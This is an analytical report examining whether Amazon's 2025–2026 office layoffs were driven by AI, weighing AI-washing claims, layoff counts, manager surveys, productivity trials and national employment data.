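Amazon's layoffs reached India, which suggests that the company wasn't mainly moving office jobs to cheaper countries. Outlook Business relayed a report that India would lose 800 to 1,000 corporate jobs in the October 2025 round, about 6% to 7% of the total. *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported that the October 2026 cuts affected staff in India as well as the United States and Britain. These cuts don't rule out offshoring, since Amazon could close one team in Bangalore and open a larger one nearby. Headcounts for each country would settle the question, but Amazon's quarterly results don't include them.

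The count of certified H-1B positions Plumb posted is a poor guide even to how many foreign workers Amazon planned to hire. Employers need a certification both to hire a new foreign worker and to extend the stay of one they already employ, so a large employer of foreign engineers would collect thousands of certifications even in a year when it hired nobody.

H-1B applications to the US Department of Labor list the occupation, workplace and wage, which could help test whether Amazon replaced its staff with cheaper visa holders. If it had, it should have applied to fill the same kinds of jobs in Seattle and Bellevue soon after the layoffs, at lower pay than the people who had left. The total number of certifications doesn't include these details.

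### Pressure and motive

In 2022, when Amazon began its previous large layoff, of 27,000 jobs, it also spent more cash than it took in, with a free cash outflow of $11.6 billion. That was before its heavy spending on AI. Amazon may therefore cut office staff whenever cash runs short, whatever it is spending the money on. If so, AI mattered to the layoffs of 2025 and 2026 because it was expensive, and an equally expensive plan to build warehouses might have had the same effect.

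Two episodes are too few to establish a habit, and Amazon had less need to cut in 2025, when its operating profit was rising quickly. The accounts show that the company was under pressure to save and had a large office workforce in which to look for savings. But they can't establish that this pressure caused the layoffs, because Amazon would have reported the same headcount, severance costs and capital expenditure if Jassy had wanted fewer management layers purely for speed and would have removed them even without the expense of data centres.

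## Why analysts think firms cite AI, and what surveys of managers add

In January and February 2026, several economists and management researchers argued that companies have reasons to attribute layoffs to AI whatever the true cause. Most were writing about companies in general, and their arguments fit Amazon poorly because it said AI was not the reason for most of its cuts. Surveys and counts of announced layoffs give some idea of how common AI-washing was at other companies.

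### Whether the software was ready

The research firm Forrester argued on 13 January that a company can't replace people with AI unless it has an AI application that does their work. It said many companies announcing AI-related layoffs had no "mature, vetted" application ready, and it has estimated that building one takes 18 to 24 months. Forrester concluded that these companies were cutting jobs for financial reasons and attributing the cuts to AI they had not yet introduced.

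TechFinitive's *Is AI coming for your job?* quotes Forrester analyst J.P. Gownder, who wrote that the firm's clients ask for advice because they are laying off a fifth of their staff due to AI. Nine times out of ten, he said, they have no AI application ready and haven't started building one.

That figure probably overstates the problem, since companies with working AI have less need for a consultant. It is also better evidence of bad planning than of dishonesty, because these clients were talking to their own adviser, not investors, and had little to gain from a false story. They may have believed that AI would soon do the work, which would make these anticipatory layoffs.

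Forrester also predicted that companies would quietly reverse more than half of the layoffs they attributed to AI. Such reversals would show that the companies still needed the workers, but not whether executives had lied or been too optimistic about AI.

This argument fits Amazon less well because the company builds and sells AI tools. Eighteen months from Jassy's June 2025 memo would end in December 2026, but Amazon had started work on many of its tools before he wrote it. The Daily Upside's *With AI Washing, C-Suite Lets Tech Take the Credit (and the Blame)* reports that Gownder also thinks AI-washing is somewhat harder in software development, where AI can quickly write good code. Software development was the largest category in Amazon's January layoffs in Washington State, so Forrester's doubts are weakest for the jobs Amazon cut most there.

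### Good news instead of bad

On 7 January, three weeks before Amazon's second round of layoffs, the forecasting firm Oxford Economics published *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026). It accepted that AI might already be eliminating jobs in vulnerable sectors, but said firms did not appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale. Ben May, its director of global macro research, suspected some firms of "trying to dress up layoffs" by attributing them to technology instead of past overhiring, according to NewsNation's *AI isn't behind most layoffs*.

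Analysts reason that investors would rather hear about new technology than about weak demand or excessive hiring, so executives with those problems are tempted to cite AI. Fabian Stephany had said in October that companies were using AI as a scapegoat, and Plumb made a similar charge after he lost his job.

Oxford Economics also noted that employers had cited AI for nearly 55,000 US job cuts in the first 11 months of 2025, or 4.5% of the total, while 1.5 million to 1.8 million Americans lose their jobs in any month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*).

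Those figures are evidence against both widespread AI-washing and mass replacement of workers by AI. If employers named AI for fewer than one in 20 of the job cuts they announced in 2025, then fewer than one in 20 of those cuts can have been AI-washing, even if AI was an attractive excuse.

Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, told Rogelberg that blaming AI spares a company from telling investors it had trouble coping with tariffs, falling immigration and uncertain policy. She said no chief executive is going to announce that they "totally mismanaged the macroeconomic situation".

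If Gimbel is right, employers should rarely name tariffs as the reason for a layoff. They did so for only 7,908 job cuts in 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Surge in January; Highest January Total Since 2009* (2026), but the number would also be small if tariffs caused few layoffs. Employers cited "market and economic conditions" for 253,206 cuts, more than four times as many as AI. This doesn't refute Gimbel, because blaming the economy also avoids admitting a mistake, but it shows that executives had an older excuse than AI and used it for more job cuts.

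Gimbel imagined a speech in which an evasive chief executive says that "the world is changing quickly" and that the company will "rightsize" and invest, but never mentions AI. Galetti used very similar language in her January memo, which referred to "a world that's changing faster than ever". A company can hide an old mistake behind talk of change without naming AI, and that argument fits Amazon better than AI-washing does. But Jassy had told investors in October that fast growth had left Amazon with many more people and more layers, which is close to the admission Gimbel says executives avoid.

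### Cuts made before the AI arrives

Wharton professor Peter Cappelli, who thinks a great many AI layoffs are anticipatory, told Lichtenberg that these companies are "just hoping" AI will do the work, and that they say it will because they think investors want to hear it. Molly Kinder, who studies AI and work at the Brookings Institution think tank, made a similar point in the New York Times article that the Oman Observer reprinted. She thinks an anticipatory layoff lets executives present themselves as "cutting-edge" and claim to have found savings, which is a much better message than saying the business is ailing.

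But a forecast that pleases investors can still be sincere. The same article reports that HP's chief executive, Enrique Lores, told investors in November 2025 that building AI into the company would lead to as many as 6,000 job cuts over the coming years. Lores did not claim that AI was already doing the work, and outsiders can check later whether it is. Cutting jobs immediately in anticipation of future AI is more suspicious, because someone has to do the work in the meantime.

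Sam Altman has said that both AI-washing and real displacement occur, which is compatible with all of this. He said he didn't know the exact percentage, but expected AI's effect on jobs to become "palpable" in the next few years, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*. The same article cites David Stout, the head of the AI company WebAI, who argued that technology founders predict mass displacement because they are under pressure to justify their spending on AI. Amazon planned about $200 billion of capital expenditure for 2026 and so had the same motive, which makes it more notable that Jassy told investors the October layoffs weren't really about AI.

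### Arguments about Amazon itself

Karan Girotra, one of the few academics who discussed Amazon specifically, doubted that the company had turned the time AI saves its employees into a smaller workforce. If a programmer finishes five hours early each week, the company gains nothing until a manager gives the programmer more work or shrinks the team.

However, Amazon's management reorganisation at the time is consistent with either explanation, because Girotra says a company must reorganise its management before AI can shrink its workforce. Meta openly combined AI with reorganisation. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in January 2026 that Meta was giving staff AI tools, "flattening teams" and seeing single employees complete projects that once needed big teams, Carrier Management reported. If Meta removes layers of management partly because of AI, Amazon could have done so too. But Meta's layoffs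 early that year were mainly in virtual reality, so Zuckerberg's remarks are a poor guide to which jobs Meta cut.

In his firm's report on January's layoffs, Andy Challenger said overhiring and excess layers of management seemed to explain Amazon's 16,000 cuts better than AI did. His job is to track layoff announcements, but he gave no evidence beyond Amazon's public statements.

Scott Dylan, the founder of an AI investment fund, was harsher. He told Quartz (2026) that Jassy had linked Amazon's cuts to AI, then "walked it back" and blamed overhiring and too many layers. This is unfair to Jassy, because his June forecast came before the layoffs and was about later years. Dylan also praised ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, for its honesty, although its explanation was almost the same as Amazon's. ASML's finance chief had said that cutting 1,700 jobs would reduce layers and let engineers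 do their work.

Jason Schloetzer, a business professor at Georgetown University, proposed a better standard in the same article. A company could say, for example, that about 150 of 500 cuts came from automating specific office functions and the other 350 from market conditions and changes of strategy. He also thought companies should say plainly if they were cutting jobs to free money for AI. Amazon's statement that AI was not the reason for "the vast majority" of cuts doesn't meet that standard, because it neither gives a number for each cause nor addresses whether the cuts were meant to free money for AI.

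### Salesforce as a comparison

Salesforce, a business software company, is a more plausible case of AI directly replacing workers. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that the company had cut 4,000 customer-support jobs because he needed "less heads" with AI, according to The Daily Upside.

Benioff named a type of work, a number of jobs and a reason, which Amazon has never done. AI can also plausibly take over customer support, because much of it is answering similar questions in writing. Forrester, which is sceptical of most AI layoffs, lists customer service representatives among the workers under most pressure from AI.

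However, Salesforce sells AI agents for customer service, so saying that they replaced 4,000 of its own staff also promotes its product. The claim would be much stronger if the company showed how many enquiries AI resolved without human help before and after the cuts, and whether it later hired support staff under another title or through a contractor.

The comparison with Salesforce is relevant to only a small part of Amazon's layoffs. Amazon also has a customer service chatbot, but its January cuts in Washington mostly affected engineers and product staff, whose work is harder to measure by counting resolved enquiries. If Salesforce's account is true, it shows that AI could replace thousands of office workers by late 2025, but not that it had done so at Amazon.

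### What Challenger's count measures

Challenger, Gray & Christmas compiles the most widely quoted figures on AI layoffs. The firm helps dismissed workers find new jobs and publishes a monthly count of the job cuts US employers announce, sorted by the reason they give. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023.

For 2025, it attributed 54,836 of 1,206,374 announced cuts to AI, or 4.5%. The economics blog Econbrowser (2026) calculated that the share would rise to 6.2% if every cut listed under "technological update" were also due to AI. The 2025 total was unusually large because it included 293,753 cuts tied to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government. Without those cuts, the 4.5% share would be 6%.

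Employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, about 21% of the total and 160% more than in the same period of 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). AI's share rose partly because other layoffs fell. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) put total cuts for those months at 692,510, down 41% from a year earlier. If the total had stayed level, the same number of AI-attributed cuts would have been about 12% of it.

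The count measures what employers announce, so it is a poor measure of how many jobs AI eliminated. It can be too high if employers exaggerate AI's role and too low if they hide it. The cuts listed under each reason in the January 2026 table add up to exactly the month's total, so the firm evidently assigns each cut to a single reason. If a job was cut both because a team was too big and because managers expected AI to help the remaining staff, it would appear under only one of those reasons.

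The monthly figures also jump around too much to track what AI can do. AI was the top reason cited from March to June 2026, and CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* reported 21,490 AI-related cuts in April. Firms then cited AI for only about 8,700 cuts from August to October combined, before the monthly figure rose from 1,265 in October to 20,992 in November. A few large announcements can produce a 16-fold increase like that in a month, even though AI tools did not improve nearly as much.

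November's biggest announcement, from the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, may have been one of them. The company said it planned to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 and named AI among its reasons. Announced cuts in Ohio, its home state, rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 a year later. If Procter & Gamble's plan makes up most of that increase and was counted under AI, then most of November's AI layoffs are jobs that people still hold and may not lose for years.

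### How Challenger classed Amazon's two rounds

The table shows how many job cuts Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded under five common reasons in the months of Amazon's announcements. It leaves out contract loss, the top reason in January with 30,784 cuts, because nearly all of those were at UPS.

| Reason | October 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-cutting | 50,437 | 3,832 |
| Artificial intelligence | 31,039 | 7,624 |
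| Market and economic conditions | 21,104 | 28,392 |
| Closings | 16,739 | 12,738 |
| Restructuring | 7,588 | 20,044 |
| All reasons | 153,074 | 108,435 |

Amazon's 16,000 cuts in January can't all be in the AI row, which contains fewer than half that many. Dow, the chemical company, tied 4,500 job cuts to AI and automation that month, and those probably account for much of the row. If so, the row could include at most about 3,100 of Amazon's cuts. The firm described Amazon as restructuring its layers of management, so the 16,000 are almost certainly under restructuring, where they would make up 80% of that category's total for the month.

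The count in the same report has little to do with where people lose their jobs. The report lists 19,526 cuts in Washington State for January, because the firm can assign announced cuts to the state where a company has its headquarters. Amazon's January notice to the state covered only 2,198 people.

It is harder to tell how Challenger, Gray & Christmas classified Amazon's 14,000 cuts in October. The firm's *October Challenger Report* (2025) doesn't name Amazon, but it attributes only 7,588 cuts to restructuring, too few to include Amazon's. The likeliest categories are therefore cost-cutting, AI or market conditions, though some 26,000 cuts fell under reasons outside the table. AI is a strong candidate because of how people read Galetti's memo. Three days before Challenger published its figures, Bloomberg's *Job Cuts From Amazon to Target Flash Warning for US Labor Market* (2025) reported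 that Amazon had "blamed artificial intelligence" for the cuts.

If the firm did put them under AI, Amazon accounts for 45% of that month's AI layoffs and about a quarter of the 2025 total of 55,000, the figure Oxford Economics and many journalists used, even though Amazon had denied that AI was the main reason. The firm would also have put two halves of what looks like one plan under different reasons, apparently because Galetti praised AI in October and didn't mention it in January.

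### What managers say in surveys

Surveys can reach employers who never announce their layoffs, and executives have less to gain from impressing researchers than from impressing shareholders. In February 2026, the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation, published the largest of these surveys, which covered thousands of senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nearly 90% said AI had had no effect on employment at their company over the previous three years, according to Rogelberg.

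This is good evidence that replacement was not widespread, but weaker evidence about Amazon, because the survey counts a small manufacturer the same as an employer of 350,000 office staff. Slightly more than one in ten executives reported some effect, and those from technology companies could easily be over-represented among them.

A Resume.org poll seems to offer direct evidence of AI-washing. Resume.org surveyed 1,000 US hiring managers in December 2025, and 59% said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because "it plays better with stakeholders" than citing financial constraints, The Daily Upside reported.

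The result is hard to take at face value. Employers cited AI for only 4.5% of the job cuts they announced that year, so if 59% of managers really were stressing it, they must have done so mostly in private conversations or when explaining hiring freezes. "Stakeholders" could mean investors or the remaining staff, and hiring managers rarely decide what a large company tells Wall Street. The statement also combines two admissions, that a manager stresses AI and that they do it for the sake of presentation, so a manager who stresses AI because it really was a factor has no obvious way to answer.

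Even if the 59% figure is accurate, managers who emphasise AI are not necessarily inventing its role. A manager who has two true reasons for a layoff and gives only the more flattering one misleads people, but AI may still have contributed.

A 2026 survey by De Lima, Johnston and Malin for the data company S&P Global is more informative because it separates companies by size. They subtracted the percentage of businesses that had cut staff because of AI from the percentage that had added staff because of it. Worldwide, the result was −5 points over the previous 12 months, whereas their earlier report had found a neutral to slightly positive effect. Among large companies, it was −8.

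These figures compare the share of businesses that added staff because of AI with the share that cut staff, so they don't show that AI eliminated 5% or 8% of jobs. If 10% of businesses added staff and 15% cut staff, the balance would be −5 whether each had cut two people or two thousand. Expectations of AI's effect on staffing over the next year differed by company size, which matters for Amazon. Small companies expected an increase, with a balance of +3, while large ones expected a decrease, with a balance of −13.

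Executives at large companies predicted that AI would shrink their workforces even in a business survey, where their answers don't move the share price. This supports the view that many companies cutting jobs in anticipation of AI sincerely expect to need fewer people. In a separate S&P survey, 24% of organisations named cutting headcount as an aim of their AI projects, while 64% named efficient processes and 59% named productive employees. A company that achieves either of those last two aims may later need fewer people.

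The S&P survey also lends some support to Forrester's doubts about unfinished software. Respondents said that only 37% of the AI projects they had started in the past year were live and delivering value, so a company that cut jobs expecting a typical new project to succeed was taking a considerable risk.

De Lima and colleagues also found that 994 companies in the S&P Global 1200, an index of large companies worldwide, had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier. They took this to mean that AI alone couldn't explain the reductions. That is reasonable, since few companies attribute job losses to AI. But total headcount is a crude measure. By its own year-end figures, Amazon gained 20,000 employees during 2025, so it would count as a growing company even though it had just begun its largest layoff of office staff.

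### Whether share prices reward AI layoffs

Most of these arguments assume that investors like layoffs more when a company attributes them to AI. Andy Challenger said in February 2026 that the market "appears to be rewarding companies that mention it", and Dylan told Quartz that the market rewards AI-washing, but neither cited a measurement.

Most of the examples that commentators offer don't involve job cuts. CBS News mentioned Allbirds, a shoe company whose shares rose about 600% after it announced a move into AI, but investors were responding to a new line of business. The Daily Upside pointed to falls in the share prices of Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell legal information, after the AI company Anthropic released a legal tool in February 2026. Those falls suggest that investors punish companies they think AI threatens, which gives executives a reason to look prepared, but they don't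 show that cutting jobs makes executives look prepared.

A proper test would compare share prices after layoffs that companies attributed to AI with prices after layoffs of similar size that they explained in other ways, adjusting for overall market movements. It would also have to exclude the effects of other news. In early 2026, for example, the payments company Block told shareholders that it was cutting nearly half its workforce and using AI to automate more work, but also that its business was accelerating. Any rise in its shares could have been a response to the growth, the savings or the AI.

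Older research gives some reason to doubt that such a reward would last. Cappelli told Lichtenberg that companies used to announce "phantom layoffs", which they never carried out, because share prices tended to rise on news of job cuts. He said the rises stopped a few decades ago, when investors realised that many of the cuts weren't happening. Investors could likewise stop rewarding AI layoffs if the promised savings don't appear.

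Still, AI-washing requires only that executives believe investors will be pleased. About 65% of companies' earnings calls for the fourth quarter of 2025 mentioned AI, according to an analysis by the data company FactSet cited by The Daily Upside. That was 331 calls, more than twice the five-year average of 149. Amazon's executives talked about AI to investors as much as anyone, which makes it harder to argue that they left it out of the January announcement because they thought investors wouldn't care.

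## What studies of productivity and employment show

AI could have directly replaced Amazon's office workers by January 2026 only if the tools available then could do a good part of their work. Trials suggest that these tools saved many people some time, and an hour or two a week across 350,000 office staff equals the working hours of thousands of employees. But researchers have found much less evidence that companies employed fewer people as a result. National employment data also showed no widespread replacement of workers by AI that winter, though the data are too coarse to show what happened at one company.

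### Coding tools before the layoffs

METR, a research group that tests AI models, ran the best-known trial of coding tools. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked through 246 tasks on open-source projects they already knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), a result METR (2026) restated in a February update. The programmers still believed AI had made them faster, according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), a case study of AI-assisted programming at a large company.

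AI tools have improved so much since the trial that its result no longer applies to current tools, but its timing makes it relevant to Amazon, which was already planning its first round of layoffs by the end of September 2025. The trial is still weak evidence about Amazon's programmers, because it had only 16 participants and they knew their projects thoroughly, so they needed help least.

The programmers' mistake about their own speed could have contributed to anticipatory layoffs. If a director asked engineers in mid-2025 whether AI was saving them time, engineers it was slowing down could have sincerely said yes, and the director could have planned cuts based on their answers.

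A much larger trial, of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third big company, found an average productivity gain of 26%. *One Developer Is All You Need* reports that junior developers got most of the gain, while senior developers who knew their code well got little or none. The trial's result therefore conflicts less with METR's than the two headline numbers suggest. This pattern doesn't show which programmers a company would cut, because AI could let a company do without some juniors or let juniors take over work from expensive seniors.

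METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because the keenest AI users did not take part. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to recruit people to work without AI half the time. It concluded that developers were probably benefiting more from AI in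 early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

The experiment closest in time to Amazon's January layoffs is consistent with anything from no effect on productivity to a large one among the heaviest AI users. METR's second sample would tend to miss people like N. Lee Plumb, who said he was among Amazon's top users of Kiro.

*Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how widely software projects use AI agents, summarises earlier research on projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor. Those projects sped up in the first two months, but over time their code grew more complex and automatic checks flagged more problems. A company that judged Cursor by those two months would overestimate how many programmers it could cut. Some Amazon staff had similar complaints about Kiro.

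Researchers also measure productivity in so many ways that their results are hard to combine. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in studies of coding assistants, while a typical study used five. They concluded that the tools can help, but the evidence does not support a simple answer for all settings.

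### How much time AI would have had to save

Many of the people Amazon laid off were not programmers. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the best trial of AI in general office work, which covered 7,137 workers at 66 large companies between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers, chosen at random, received Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into their email, documents and video meetings.

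Workers with access to Copilot spent an average of 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. Those who used it in more than half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of their email time. They may also have finished documents 5% to 25% faster. Time spent in meetings did not change. Some of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, though the finding about meetings does not favor the product.

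These savings are small, but so is the share of office staff that Amazon cut in January, at 4.6%. The remaining staff could in principle cover the work if AI reduced everyone's workload by about 1.8 hours in a 40-hour week. The table converts hours into jobs the same way.

| Time saved per person in a 40-hour week | Equivalent number of jobs among 350,000 staff |
|---|---|
| 1.3 hours (average for workers given Copilot) | 11,400 |
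| 1.8 hours | 16,000, the January round |
| 3.4 hours | 30,000, both rounds |
| 3.6 hours (regular Copilot users) | 31,500 |

AI therefore did not have to be able to do anyone's whole job to make 16,000 jobs unnecessary. By January 2026 office staff had better tools than the ones in this trial, and Amazon was pressing its employees to use them. Dillon and colleagues found that, of the factors they measured, where a person worked was the best predictor of how much they used Copilot. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one company to 75% at another. A company with dashboards and an 80% target would probably be near the top of that range.

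But the table assumes that a company can benefit from every saved minute, and the trial gives little reason to think it can. Regular users gained about four hours a week of uninterrupted time for other work. They did not take on new responsibilities or write noticeably more documents, and nothing in the results suggests that their employers needed fewer workers.

### Why a faster worker need not mean fewer workers

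Suppose five programmers each spend 12 hours a week writing code, and an AI tool cuts that to six. The code contains more mistakes than before, so each programmer spends two extra hours a week checking colleagues' work. The team saves 20 hours a week in all, or half of one full-time job. That isn't enough to lay off a programmer, and if the team has a long list of unfinished projects, the obvious use for the time is to start the next one.

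Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms using records of 300 million work events, such as code changes, task tickets and calendar entries. The firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare firms that already had it with firms that didn't yet. Coding assistants and agents made programmers more productive at coding, but the gains did not fully carry through to the firms' software output or to employment.

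The paper attributes the shortfall for agents to code review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes. Amazon's cloud division introduced mandatory peer review after the December outage, so it may have had the same bottleneck.

The study first appeared on 7 January 2026, three weeks before Amazon's second round of layoffs, and its finding on employment is the most relevant of any productivity study here. But the finding is an average over 718 firms, so a few could have cut many programmers because of AI while the rest cut none. Karan Girotra's point about reorganisation suggests that those few would be the firms that had rebuilt their management to use the saved time.

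Other firms did replace workers with software. *Payrolls to Prompts*, a February 2026 study of company spending, found that the businesses most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of labour spending with about three cents of AI spending. At that price, a company with suitable work has a strong reason to switch. But the paper warns that this substitution within firms doesn't imply fewer jobs overall, since demand for people who can run AI systems might grow faster.

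AI can also change what people work on. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, it asked how much more value they created with AI rather than how much time they saved. It gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that they might never have built without it. In that case, nobody would have paid for the hours that AI appears to save. Some of the time savings that Amazon's teams reported could be of this kind, and those savings wouldn't justify layoffs.

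### How quickly the tools changed in 2026

Trying a coding agent in December 2026 gives a misleading idea of what Amazon had in January. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public AI models were rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were getting harder to measure. If the length of task that models can complete doubled every four months, for example, models in late November could handle tasks almost six times as long as those available when Galetti announced the 16,000 cuts.

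METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared how quickly people worked with two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and the newer Fable 5. METR randomly assigned each participant one of the models and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. This 1.8-fold difference comes on top of any time the older model already saved, though the study was a pilot with a single task. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, too late for it to have replaced any of the workers Amazon laid off in January.

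*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as saying that until December 2025 AI was "not actually good enough to do any of the jobs" that companies were cutting. If he is right, AI could not have directly replaced the 14,000 people Amazon cut in October, and probably not the 16,000 it cut in January, since Amazon seems to have settled the size of the second round by December. But if Salesforce's account of its customer-support cuts is true, AI could already do some of the jobs that companies were cutting before then.

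A director who saw how quickly AI tools improved through 2025 could reasonably have expected them to do much more by the time the laid-off staff had left. That makes it easier to understand why a company might cut jobs in anticipation. But the tools' later performance doesn't show that Amazon's directors relied on such a forecast.

### What national data showed that winter

Martha Gimbel's Yale Budget Lab looks for AI's effects in the mix of occupations and in how long people from AI-exposed occupations stay unemployed. Exposed occupations are those with many tasks that current AI systems can do or speed up. The mix is the share of American workers in each kind of job. If clerks fell from 10% of workers to 8% while nurses rose from 5% to 7%, the mix would have shifted by two percentage points. Widespread replacement should make the mix shift unusually fast, away from exposed occupations.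 It should also keep people from those occupations unemployed for longer, since they would struggle to find similar jobs.

Five days after Amazon's January announcement, Rogelberg reported that the lab had found no sign of major disruption in the mix of jobs or in how long people stayed unemployed. The mix had changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but not fast enough to suggest a massive shift, and people from jobs highly exposed to AI were not unemployed for longer than before. She thought this lent some support to Amazon's claim that its cuts were not about AI.

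An earlier account of the research, Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*, compared the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release, to August 2025, with the years after the arrival of computers and the internet. The mix of occupations had changed slightly faster this time, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT existed. The share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI had stayed steady. The researchers wrote that their method might miss "a small fire starting on the stove" but would clearly detect a burning house.

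The timing limits what these results can show about Amazon. August 2025 was before either round of layoffs. A later version of the Yale analysis used data through March 2026 and still found no significant change, according to Fortune. But most of the people cut in January had until late April, after that data ended, to find another role at Amazon.

Goldman Sachs's AI adoption tracker of 16 January 2026 also found that "very few employees were affected by corporate layoffs attributed to AI" since December, according to Carrier Management. The bank thought AI might be having some effect in marketing, graphic design, customer service and especially technology. The tracker came out 12 days before Amazon announced the 16,000 cuts. Even if it had come out afterwards, it would have been weak evidence about them, because it relied on what employers said, and Amazon said most of the cuts had nothing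 to do with AI.

Goldman's work on job openings relies less on how companies explain their layoffs. Goldman economist Ronnie Walker reviewed earnings commentary from nearly all S&P 500 companies. Fortune (2025) reported in December that he found no link between AI exposure and employment across the economy, but that companies that had discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply. By March, those companies had cut openings by 12%, compared with 8% for all companies, according to Fortune (2026). The difference could reflect AI, or it could arise because the companies that talk most about AI are technology firms that hired too many people in 2021.

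### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of job losses concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in AI-exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to other occupations by September 2025. Employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks instead of helping people do them.

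The 16% figure controls for shocks that affect a whole firm. If a company freezes all hiring because it overhired in 2021, the freeze affects both young programmers and young warehouse supervisors, so it shouldn't widen the gap between them. This makes pandemic overhiring a less convincing explanation of the result, though a company could have overhired programmers in particular.

The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* puts employment among young people in exposed jobs 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. This gap is not the share of those young people who lost their jobs. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) reported that the gap was about 15% in July 2025 by the same measure, so it grew fairly slowly during a year in which AI improved very quickly.

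The researchers call the pattern descriptive and do not claim that AI caused it. It persists when they exclude technology firms and control for remote work and rising interest rates, but it shrinks when they control for education. Some of the divergence also began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Huxiu reported that in the new version, the results depend more on the choice of statistical model once the researchers control for each firm's overall hiring. That weakens the argument against overhiring as an explanation.

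Even if AI caused the whole gap, the study would not explain Amazon's layoffs. The gap comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, and the researchers found no comparable gap for experienced workers. Amazon did nearly the opposite of this national pattern. It laid off existing staff, including many senior managers and directors, and planned to take on 11,000 interns and new graduates in the same year.

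Later studies mostly agree that hiring has changed more than firing:

- Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a study for the Cleveland Fed, found that since late 2022 unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations, especially among the young. People in those occupations were not leaving their jobs at a faster rate, but they were taking longer to find new ones.
- Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI*, found that French companies had cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations. Contract terminations had fallen too, and companies that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from others in total employment.
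- Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported an estimate that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth before the pandemic would have predicted. The researchers behind it said the missing workers had never been hired in the first place. They also named interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring as possible causes.

### The dispute in late 2026

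By the end of 2026, the main studies agreed that AI had not caused mass unemployment. The Yale Budget Lab's 14 October update found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). This was the first Yale result to come well after Amazon's January job losses took effect. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* also found no widespread displacement.

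Researchers still disagreed about AI's effect on young workers. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau paper, found that initial employment had fallen by five percentage points among graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees. Their initial earnings had fallen by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. But Fairlie and Wu found no jump in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, compared either with earlier summers or with other groups of workers. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching for one did not change the result.

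Both could be right. If the most exposed degrees account for a fifth of graduates, a five-point fall in their employment rate lowers the rate for all graduates by only one point, which is hard to distinguish from noise in a survey. Graduates who settle for a worse job also aren't counted as unemployed, though the earnings figures still include their pay.

Kaymak's result is harder to reconcile with Yale's, because he found that people from exposed occupations were taking longer to find work, and the Yale analyses up to March did not find this. He found the biggest rise in unemployment among young workers, who are a small part of the workforce, so an average over all ages could hide some of it. One of the two methods may also be picking up noise.

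Goldman Sachs had moved slightly towards the view that AI was affecting employment. Its economist Elsie Peng separated jobs where AI replaces people from jobs where it helps them, and found losses in the first group and gains in the second. Goldman Sachs called the overall effect a "modest net drag" on the US labour market. A Fortune headline put the bank's estimate at 16,000 lost jobs a month. Benzinga's *Goldman Sachs Sounds New AI Jobs Alarm* reported that by August, employment in call centres, software publishing, management consulting and advertising had fallen below its historical trend.

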